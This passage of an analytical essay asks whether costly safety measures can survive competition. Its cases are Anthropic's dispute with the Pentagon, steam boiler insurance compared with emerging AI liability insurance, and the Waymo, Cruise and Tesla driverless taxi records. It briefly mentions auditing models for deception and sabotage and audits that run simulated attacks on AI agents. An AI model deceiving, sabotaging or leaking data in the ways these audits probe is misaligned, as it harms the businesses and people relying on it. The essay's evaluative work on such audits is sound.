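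Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the labels as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

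Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it has an interest in giving a high figure because it is asking courts to undo the damage. The contract was worth only about 0.3% of the company's annualised revenue in August 2026, so most of a loss that large would have to come from other customers, such as military contractors.

Other people liked Anthropic better for refusing. The day after Anthropic lost the contract, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some social media users were urging people to drop ChatGPT because OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Downloading an app is free, so the downloads show sympathy more than willingness to pay.

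The share of Ramp's customers paying for Anthropic rose by 14.9 percentage points between January and April, after rising by 11.6 points in the previous nine months. The dispute may have contributed, but one of Anthropic's largest monthly gains had already come in January, before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Claude Code was spreading throughout this period.

These limits restricted how customers could use Claude without making it perform worse. Claude answered a general's permitted questions as well as anyone else's, and a hospital or software company lost nothing when Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons. Such limits impose a safety tax only when customers want the forbidden use or object to a supplier setting any limits. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether buyers would tolerate slower answers or blocked requests.

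It does show that a developer can keep an expensive restriction for most of a year and still prosper. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. If the loss ran to billions, the refusal would have paid for itself only by earning public goodwill worth as much. More likely, the company's leaders were willing to give up some profit for something they believed in, and its success in other markets allowed them to.

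### What an AI rating would need

A car with a good crash rating protects its buyer from a harm that could happen to them. The test imitates that harm, and real crashes are common enough for researchers to check whether cars that do well in tests also do well on the road. IIHS could compare how often cars with and without emergency braking had rear-end collisions.

AI models have plenty of tests but no equivalent of this one. Petri, the automated auditor that Rinehart relied on, scores models for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. But a bank can't tell from a better score how many costly mistakes it would avoid, because that depends on what it asks the model to do and how closely its staff check the work. A law firm using the same model might suffer mainly from invented court cases, and a software company from deleted files. Either one standard test would have to predict all of these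 harms, or each industry would need its own test.

A rating for AI would also go out of date sooner. A car's door latches stay the same after the test, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards after selling it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Testers would have to repeat their work after important changes and keep some of the questions secret. In Amazon's comparison, the leading open models did well on a widely used test and badly on private tasks, which suggests how much a score on a public test can overstate a model's abilities.

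The hardest problem for safety ratings is harm to people other than the buyer. Safeguards against misuse do little for the buyer, so even a perfect measure of them might not affect what the buyer chooses. Car ratings partly address this by including pedestrian safety in their criteria. IIHS requires a pedestrian detection system for its highest award, and Consumer Reports requires one for its top picks, so a carmaker that wants to attract buyers with these ratings has to protect pedestrians too.

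An AI rating could combine the two kinds of safety in the same way. A bank looking for a model that won't invent figures would then favour developers that also had strong safeguards against misuse. This would work only if the rating predicted the bank's own losses well enough for the bank to care about it.

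## Insurers: steam boilers and AI liability cover

An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it has a strong reason to find out whether a product is safe. If it can tell careful customers from careless ones, it can charge the careful ones less, and that saving (I in the adoption condition) may cover the cost of a safety measure. American insurers have tried this with steam boilers since the 1860s, and several now hope to do the same with AI.

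### A policy that came with an inspector

Steam powered the factories, sawmills and ships of the nineteenth century, and boilers often exploded. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, British steam users formed an association in Manchester that inspected boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. In 1859 another British company began offering insurance along with inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866, as Fitch recounted in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for the company's fiftieth anniversary. Hartford had no American competitor for 17 years.

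Many owners at the time regarded explosions as acts of God. According to Munich Re, which now owns Hartford, the founders saw the insurance mainly as an incentive to inspect boilers and a guarantee that the inspections were good. If an inspector missed a defect, the company might have to pay a claim.

Hartford's founders had little experience to go on, so they set premiums largely by judgment, at 1 to 1.5% of the sum insured each year and never less than $30. Fitch gives the example of a factory that insured two boilers for $750 each and its machinery and buildings for another $2,500. At a pressure of 80 pounds, the factory paid 1% of the $4,000 total, or $40 a year. Higher pressures could raise this to $60.

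By 1916 about half of all premium income went to inspections. If the share was similar in the early years, Hartford spent about $20 a year inspecting that factory. It recovered that amount if inspections lowered the yearly chance of a total loss by half a percentage point, since 0.5% of $4,000 is $20. Fitch was sure that inspections paid for themselves, and warned that an insurer that skimped on them risked a rise in claims much larger than its savings.

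On routine visits, inspectors checked that gauges, safety valves and other fittings worked. They also tested some boilers with water under pressure and climbed inside others to look for corrosion, cracks and deposits. Owners had to shut a boiler down for an internal inspection. According to the hobby magazine Farm Collector, the superintendent of an Ohio engine maker pointed out that most boilers ran all week, so inspectors would have to do this work at weekends. Besides the premium, owners paid for repairs and sometimes lost working time.

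Hartford refused to insure a boiler that was not in good repair, according to an 1869 company report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Its inspectors still found many defects in the boilers it accepted. In January 1871 they examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of which they considered dangerous, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). That is about 16 dangerous defects per 100 boilers. In November 1889 they visited 9,204 boilers and found 681 dangerous defects, or about 7 per 100. Hartford's customers seem to have been running safer boilers by then, unless inspectors had changed what they counted as dangerous.

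These figures come from *The Locomotive*, Hartford Steam Boiler's monthly journal. It also reports that inspectors condemned 478 boilers in 1889, more than twice as many as exploded in the whole country. Some of the condemned boilers would probably have exploded.

No general law made owners buy this service, and their competitors could do without it. Even so, the number of boilers Hartford visited in a month grew ninefold in under 19 years. This safety measure cost an owner 1% of the insured value every year, plus repairs, but it survived competition because it protected the owner against losing the factory and, if that failed, provided money to rebuild it.

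### Boilers without insurance

Hartford also tried to count every boiler explosion in the country, relying mostly on newspaper reports:

| Year | Boilers exploded | People killed | Killed or injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 814 |
| 1887 | 198 | 264 | 652 |
| 1889 | 180 | 304 | 737 |

The 1880 figures come from Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, and the 1887 explosion count comes from *Steam*, a trade book of the period. The counts are rough. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 explosions for 1880. Hartford sorted explosions by boiler type, not by whether the boiler was insured, so the totals can't show how much safer its customers were.

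Boilers kept exploding two decades after inspection and insurance became available. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, more than any other group. Fitch blamed their high accident rate partly on poor care.

Insurance was a worse bargain for a small sawmill than for a large factory. A mill that wanted only $1,000 of cover still paid the $30 minimum premium, which was 3% of the sum insured. Inspectors also spent more time and money per boiler when travelling between small, scattered sites, and Fitch argued that premiums should reflect this.

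Insurers had no control over the worst boilers. Hartford could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler, but the owner could keep running it. Refusal saved the company from paying claims while leaving the people who worked beside the boiler in danger.

### How the law reached them

The explosion that did most to change the law involved a boiler that Hartford had insured. On March 20, 1905, the boiler blew up at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, bringing down part of the building and starting a fire. In all, 58 people died and 117 were injured. According to Hartford's account, reposted on a railway forum as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), the boiler had been inspected and insured since 1891. An inspector had pronounced it perfectly safe the previous December, and it exploded the day after workers fired it up again.

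The cause was probably a crack in a "lap joint", where two steel plates overlapped. Hartford's inspectors found thousands of cracks a year, according to the New England Historical Society, but they couldn't see between the plates of such a joint. Hartford had an obvious interest in arguing that its inspector could not have found the crack, but state inspectors and inspectors from other insurers testified that no known test would have revealed it.

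Massachusetts responded with the strictest boiler law in the country. Ohio followed in 1911, a year after an explosion in the city of Canton killed at least 15 people. Opponents had blocked two earlier bills there. Supporters of the law complained that dealers were bringing in old boilers that Indiana and other states had banned, and covering them with paint and tar to make them look sound.

From 1912 Ohio required a thorough internal and external inspection of most boilers every year and set a maximum pressure for each. It exempted several kinds, including farm engines and locomotives. It also banned lap joints in new boilers, which posed a hazard that inspectors could not detect. In 1914–15 the mechanical engineers' society published the first comprehensive code for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers, according to Invention & Technology, and many states adopted it.

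The states also made use of the insurers. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 13*, which is current law, lets an insurance company's inspector carry out the required inspection instead of a state official. The Maine Legislature's bill *Legislative Document No. 719* exempted owners of insured boilers from the state's inspection fees. Rules like these make insurance more attractive, because an owner who has to pay for inspections anyway saves much less by going without a policy.

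### How much credit insurers deserve

Insurance alone did not bring down the number of explosions. In the years just before Ohio's law, a boiler exploded in the United States about once a day, roughly twice as often as in the 1880s. The country had many more boilers by then, so the average boiler may have become safer, but the total fell only after states began to require inspections and regulate design.

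The history of locomotives suggests that inspection could work without insurance. Fitch reported that most locomotives were uninsured and that their boilers had an excessively high rate of accidents. Federal rules then required government approval of their design, construction and inspection, and explosions declined noticeably within a few years. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) found that federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s.

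Insurers still made a large contribution. They trained inspectors, showed that regular inspection could find dangerous defects, and gave the states a system to build on. But they could not make the most careless owners take part.

Boiler insurance had four advantages. First, explosions were frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. Second, engineers knew what usually caused them. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* lists 1,046 cases, mostly from Britain, and suggests a cause for 649. It attributes only 9 of those to outside events such as lightning, and the rest to corrosion, overloaded safety valves, bad construction, weak tubes or too little water. Marten worked for a boiler insurer, but his list of causes fits what Hartford's inspectors kept finding.

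Third, an inspector could usually detect the problem in time. Marten called corrosion the greatest danger to boilers and thought moderate vigilance was enough to spot it. There were exceptions besides Brockton. Farm Collector reprints an account of an insurance inspector killed when a boiler in Rochester exploded less than five minutes after he entered the room.

Finally, the owner bore much of the damage. An explosion could destroy the owner's factory, and Hartford's policies also came to cover deaths and injuries. New liability and compensation laws later made employers pay more when workers were injured, which gave them more reason to prevent explosions and to buy larger policies.

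### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Hartford, now known as HSB, began offering AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026, according to Insure Your Agent, a website that promotes such cover. Other insurers are trying to avoid the same risks.

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. If a company's chatbot misled a customer, the insurer might have to pay because the policy did not exclude the claim. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers are carrying much of this risk without charging for it. This "silent" cover does nothing for safety, because a business pays the same premium whether or not it tests its AI.

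In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard wording used in much of the US insurance market, released its first AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims by other people. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that some insurers are excluding AI while others, particularly in cyber insurance, are expressly covering it.

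Exclusions can encourage safety in a crude way. A business that loses its cover has to pay for its AI's mistakes itself, which raises A, the accident losses it can avoid by being careful. It also has a reason to look for a specialist policy, whose seller is more likely to ask how the AI works.

### Policies tied to an audit

The closest counterpart to Hartford's original business is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025 with $15 million from investors. It focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or moving money. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would combine a safety standard, independent audits and insurance, with prices that reflect how safe each system is.

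The standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements. One, according to the promotional essay *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, is that a company hire outsiders at least every three months to evaluate cases in which its AI made things up. Auditors review how the company handles data and whether it can respond to an incident. They also try to make the agent fail, leak data or act dangerously. An audit includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Agent Insured, a site that markets AI insurance.

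The best-known buyer is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. In February 2026 it took out what AIUC called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and invented answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

AIUC has advertised limits of up to $50 million. Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million per organisation. Reliable prices are scarce. Agent Insured gives a range of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, which it describes as an early observation about the market. That is 0.3 to 0.9% of the sum insured, a little less than Hartford charged in its early years.

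### Whether a safer system pays less

Prices in that range vary with how independently the AI acts, what industry it works in, and how well the company manages it. This suggests that careful companies get some discount, but the evidence comes from people who sell or promote the policies. A lower price for a certified agent would not prove that the agent causes fewer losses, because proving that would take several years of claims, which this market has not had.

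Even a generous discount would be small compared with the cost of many safety measures. If the whole difference between the cheapest and most expensive policies came from safety, a company would save $30,000 a year, enough to pay an engineer for seven or eight weeks at the $4,000 a week assumed earlier. At the highest rate, $50 million of cover would cost $450,000 a year, so the discount could not exceed that. Such savings might matter to a start-up, but hardly to a frontier developer with billions in revenue.

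The audit may earn a company more through sales than through the discount, since one large contract could be worth far more. AIUC argues that large customers hesitate to use an agent because their security staff want test results and their lawyers want to know who will pay for mistakes. A certificate and an insurance policy address both concerns. In the adoption condition, this reward is part of B, the extra profit from buyers.

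Hartford employed the inspectors and paid the claims, so it lost money if it passed bad boilers. AIUC, by contrast, writes the standard, accredits the auditors and earns commission on the policies, but a licensed insurer pays the claims, as the security company Mindgard explains in *AIUC-1 Explained*. A strict audit could therefore cost AIUC commission, while the insurer would bear the initial losses from a lax one. The insurer can limit this problem by checking AIUC's decisions or ending the partnership if claims are too high.

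### Everyday mistakes by AI agents

Ordinary errors by AI agents meet some of the conditions that helped boiler insurance, including that they seem to be common enough. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

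The business that uses an agent also bears at least some of the damage. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It lost and had to honour the discount. But responsibility is less clear when one company makes the model, another builds an agent on it and a third uses the agent. Insurance Business predicts that the user will blame the developer, and that the developer will say the user set the agent up badly. An insurer can't reward the right company for being careful until it knows which one will have to pay.

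The comparison with boilers is weaker on causes and inspections. A boiler inspector could point to the corroded plate, but an auditor can find that an AI agent gave a wrong refund in 3% of trials without knowing why. The insurer may not need to know why if failures in the audit predict failures in use. But they could stop doing so whenever a developer updates the model, and GovAI doubts that traditional methods of pricing risk can keep up with AI.

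Unlike boilers, agents can also fail together, because thousands of businesses may use agents built on the same model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each pay $45,000 a year for a policy, which comes to $450 million in premiums. If a bad update costs each business $50,000, the claims come to $500 million, more than the whole year's premiums. GovAI considers this risk of simultaneous losses one of the main obstacles to insuring agents. It thinks policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the whole industry cooperates.

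If insurers can manage these problems, they could reward developers for making agents more accurate and less likely to leak data. They have much less reason to reward safeguards such as Fable 5's blocks on virology. A company that sells a customer-service agent is unlikely to face a claim if somebody else uses the same underlying model to plan an attack.

### Catastrophes and compulsory cover

The worst AI accidents would exceed any policy now on sale. AIUC estimates that a catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage and that the wider economic loss could reach trillions (quoted in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). The direct damage alone would be about 2,000 times the largest limit AIUC has advertised. AIUC benefits when people worry about such losses, but even a tenth of its estimate would far exceed that limit.

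Boiler insurers had a smaller version of this problem. They once considered $5,000 suitable cover for a boiler, but the Brockton explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property. They raised their limits to several hundred thousand dollars and passed part of the risk to other insurers. Fitch still thought nobody could predict how often such disasters would happen or what they would cost, and recommended the best possible inspections instead.

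Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, who could not recover all their losses by suing. A company can lose no more than its assets, even in a $100 billion accident, so a developer that cares only about profit has too little reason to insure against harm beyond that amount.

One possible remedy is to make insurance compulsory, as nearly every US state does for drivers. A developer would need a policy before releasing, or perhaps before training, a sufficiently powerful model. Insurers would then have a reason to demand safeguards and audits, and no developer subject to the law could undercut its rivals by going uninsured. Boiler laws similarly constrained owners who could otherwise have kept operating after Hartford refused to insure them.

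Another approach would be to copy the American system for nuclear power. Plant owners must buy private insurance, and all of them must contribute to a common fund if an accident at any plant costs more than its insurance covers. In return, the law caps their liability. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to monitor each other's safety, because each would have to help pay for a rival's accident.

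Both schemes have a serious weakness, which is that an insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. If the law required $1 billion of cover, a developer whose worst accident would cost $1 billion would pay the same premium as one whose worst accident, equally likely, would cost $100 billion. Raising the required limit would help only if insurers were willing to sell such large policies. If they weren't, the requirement would act as a ban, and insurers would decide which models could go on sale.

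Compulsory cover would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers, and it would do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A high premium, like the fixed costs of audits, could favour the largest companies.

Another objection is that nobody has the data to set a fair price. Hartford's founders also had little data and still sold useful insurance, but they could correct their early guesses because boilers exploded every few days. An insurer that misjudged the risk of an AI catastrophe might collect premiums for years without any sign of its mistake. Until a catastrophe happened, its prices would depend on how well auditors could judge a developer's safeguards.

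## Driverless taxis: permits, crash records and market share

Insurers and regulators can count the crashes of an AI that drives a car, whereas nobody has the data to price an AI catastrophe. Three American companies have sold rides in driverless taxis: Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; Cruise, which belonged mostly to GM; and Tesla, which builds its own cars. They offered much the same service but made different choices about safety, and by late 2026 the most cautious company was far ahead.

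### What caution cost Waymo

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. These sensors have different weaknesses, so one can detect what another misses. Cruise used a similar mix. Tesla relies on cameras, which are much cheaper.

The companies don't publish the full cost of their cars. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, compared the price of a fully equipped Waymo car to a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for more than $100,000. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in 2024 that its two-seat Cybercab would cost less than $30,000. Both men had reason to make their cars sound cheap, and Waymo has since designed a car with fewer sensors, so the current difference in cost is uncertain.

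Suppose the extra cost is $75,000 per car, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year for five years. That adds 30 cents a mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Each mile with a passenger therefore has to cover about 60 cents, or $3 on a five-mile ride. That is 15% of a $20 fare, more than the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Not all of it is a safety tax, because better sensors may also let a car work where cameras alone would not be enough.

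Waymo also moved slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports that its driverless cars covered only 65,000 miles from January 2019 to September 2020. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Little more than a year later it was also operating in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, and GM was telling investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from it in 2025.

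Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against set criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company tries to compare its cars with a reasonably safe driver, because outperforming people at their worst would prove little. Waymo publishes its methods but decides for itself whether a car has passed. Its crash record provides a check on those decisions, but only after the cars are on the road.

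Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). It began removing the observers in January 2026. The table shows how far apart the two surviving companies were:

| Date | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million driverless miles | None |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | None |
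| June–July 2026 | 271.3 million | 380,000 |
| September 2026 | Service in 13 metropolitan areas | Nearly 2 million driverless miles |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 cars | About 1,000 cars, not all in use |

Waymo's December mileage comes from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and its June mileage comes from Waymo. The number of areas comes from Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Tesla doesn't disclose the size of its fleet. The figure of 1,000 is an NHTSA estimate reported by Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. Lambert suspects that it includes cars Tesla has registered but does not yet use.

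Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them with $5 billion it has borrowed, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

### How Cruise lost its permits

A driverless taxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets a company test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally use them commercially. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

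The crash figures up to that month already gave some reason to worry about Cruise. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared both companies with Uber's human drivers in the same city:

| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers (2020) | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
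| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

If Waymo and Cruise had had the same crash rate, Waymo would have had about 34 of their 58 crashes instead of 14, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Bad data might explain part of it. Cruise had already published an analysis of its first million driverless miles, but the table lists fewer miles than that, so its true crash rate may have been lower. The comparison with human drivers is even less reliable, because driverless companies had to report every scrape and Uber drivers did not always do so.

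Cruise claimed that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. It assumed that those drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles, which is four times the rate Uber reported. Chen and Shladover thought the research behind that assumption might have counted some crashes twice. Because there was no agreed benchmark, Cruise could pick one that made it look safe, and it received its permit.

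On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first public statements described the collision but not the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video the next day, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what the video showed. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

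On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million. In a deal with federal prosecutors, it also admitted filing a false report and paid another $500,000. Losing permission to operate was a much heavier penalty than these payments, which were trivial for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion.

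GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The concealment probably did more than the crash to make California react so harshly. Cruise had kept its permits after earlier accidents, including a collision with a fire engine in August 2023, after which the DMV only asked it to halve its fleet. But officials learned about the dragging and about Cruise's silence at much the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. A car that drives off with an injured person underneath it would have alarmed any regulator, so Cruise might still have faced a suspension if it had reported the dragging at once. It could then have ended the suspension by fixing the software, but a repair was not enough once the DMV had stopped believing the company's reports.

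The crash and the concealment only partly explain why GM gave up 14 months later. By then Cruise was driving again in other states with people behind the wheel, and GM could have paid for a slow return. But Waymo had kept expanding, and catching up would have cost GM much more. A company with no strong competitor might have survived the same suspension.

### How strong the evidence for Waymo is

Several studies have found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Waymo did two of them with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, using insurance claims. The rest use crash reports.

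| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | Main results compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo, first study | 3.8 million | 76% fewer property damage claims, no injury claims |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, second study | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer crashes reported to police, 80% fewer with injuries |
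| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

Liability claims are useful because they mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. In the first Swiss Re study, researchers compared Waymo with private cars insured in the same postal areas. They used 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving, according to Waymo. Chen and Shladover objected that the human mileage was an estimate and that the study combined San Francisco and Phoenix, which have very different driving conditions.

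The second study covered four cities. According to Waymo's summary, quoted by Human Progress, the company had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had 26. Both injury claims were still open. Although two is a small number, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If only the number of Waymo's claims is treated as uncertain, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims is about 72% to 99%.

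Waymo's cars are new, while many people drive old ones without modern safety features, so the researchers also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, according to Waymo (2024).

Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes Waymo's partnership with Swiss Re as unpaid, but Waymo staff helped write the studies. The best independent evidence comes from IIHS. To make the figures comparable, its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not crashes, leaving 736 incidents. They kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

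After exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in almost 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles on comparable roads in the same places, according to Collision Repair Mag. Those are rates of 1.3 and 4.1 crashes per million miles, respectively.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely by city. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, but that means little because its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have about two crashes.

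In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in crashes that injure someone. The company adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that assumption, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, rather than 82%.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo didn't carry passengers on freeways during the study period, and 22% of police-reported crashes happen there. IIHS left freeways out of the human figures too, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how safe Waymo is at high speed. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle have fallen by the same 82%. This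 is a good answer, because empty seats can't explain that reduction.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have. It doesn't use mileage figures, so it can't show how often either crashes, but its results are broadly consistent with the earlier findings.

It is still unclear how driverless taxis compare with a good driver. The averages for human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

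Waymo kept its California permits despite several recalls and federal investigations. In 2024 it recalled its software twice, first after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed, and again after a car hit a utility pole. In 2025 it issued recalls over collisions with gates and chains and over cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. NHTSA investigated the school bus problem, and opened another investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. A software recall is cheap because Waymo can send the correction to every car remotely, so reporting a fault harms the company much less than losing a regulator's trust.

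### What Tesla's record can show so far

In July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human observer or a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But Tesla's reports to NHTSA include three driverless crashes a month from May to July. These may all have been minor, but outsiders can't check Tesla's claim because it depends on what the company considers notable.

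Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of Tesla, analyses the company's crash reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. By the end of September, Tesla had reported 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million miles. One of the crashes put somebody in hospital.

The title's claim that Tesla's taxis are less safe than people doesn't follow from these figures. If 22% of the crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the older data that IIHS examined, Tesla's rate would be 2.6 per million miles, between Waymo's 1.3 and the human rate of 4.1. If all the crashes were that serious, Tesla's rate would be three times the human rate. The share is probably above 22%, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in 2025, but nobody has sorted Tesla's crashes the way IIHS sorted Waymo's. Serious crashes are too rare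 to settle the question yet, since at Waymo's rate 2 million miles would produce only one or two crashes with injuries.

Some details are more worrying than the totals. A remote employee was steering the car in five of Tesla's crashes, three of which happened after Tesla began removing observers. In at least four of the five, the software had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, a smaller competitor.

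According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), the Cybercab entered commercial service in Austin on September 3 and had eight crashes in about two months. It is hard to judge the car's safety from that number without the mileage. NHTSA has asked how Tesla certified the Cybercab and is considering a petition that accuses Tesla's taxis of speeding near schools. Lambert notes that the petition is based on three videos and that NHTSA has counted four incidents, none of them a crash.

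### Why the most careful company leads

Waymo is probably the best example in AI of a company that spent heavily on safety and beat less cautious rivals. Its success has several possible explanations, and only some of them are evidence against the claim that safety measures must cost almost nothing to survive competition.

Permits are the explanation that most weakens that claim. California removed Cruise from the market and still doesn't let Tesla sell driverless rides, while Waymo gave more than 1.5 million rides in the state in September 2026 alone. In the adoption condition, permission to operate in San Francisco and Los Angeles is a large reward, and only companies that satisfy the regulator get it. But California had given Cruise its permits when Cruise's crash record looked much worse than Waymo's. It removed Cruise because of a shocking accident and a misleading account of it, not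 because it had compared crash rates.

Insurance explains much less. In the second Swiss Re study, Waymo avoided about 69 property damage claims and 24 injury claims. If the average property damage claim cost $6,000 and the average injury claim cost $25,000 (both figures are invented), Waymo saved 4 cents a mile. That is less than a seventh of the 30 cents a mile assumed earlier for its more expensive cars.

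Passengers may have rewarded Waymo too, but they can't learn from their own rides which company is safer. Someone who rides ten miles a day would be in a crash that injures someone about once in 73 years with average human drivers and about once in 400 years with Waymo. Passengers do notice sudden braking, a car that seems confused or a frightening story in the news, so they can reward a company for a smooth ride or a good reputation. That company may also be the safer one, partly by luck and partly because a system that sees the road well tends to drive both smoothly and safely.

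Waymo may lead simply because its cars drive better, which is the main reason to doubt that it is a counterexample. A company can't remove the human driver until its software is good enough, so much of what Waymo spent on safety also went into making a product it could sell. That spending doesn't contradict the claim that safety measures must cost almost nothing to survive competition. Unlike Fable 5's blocks on virology, avoiding pedestrians doesn't make the product worse for the customer.

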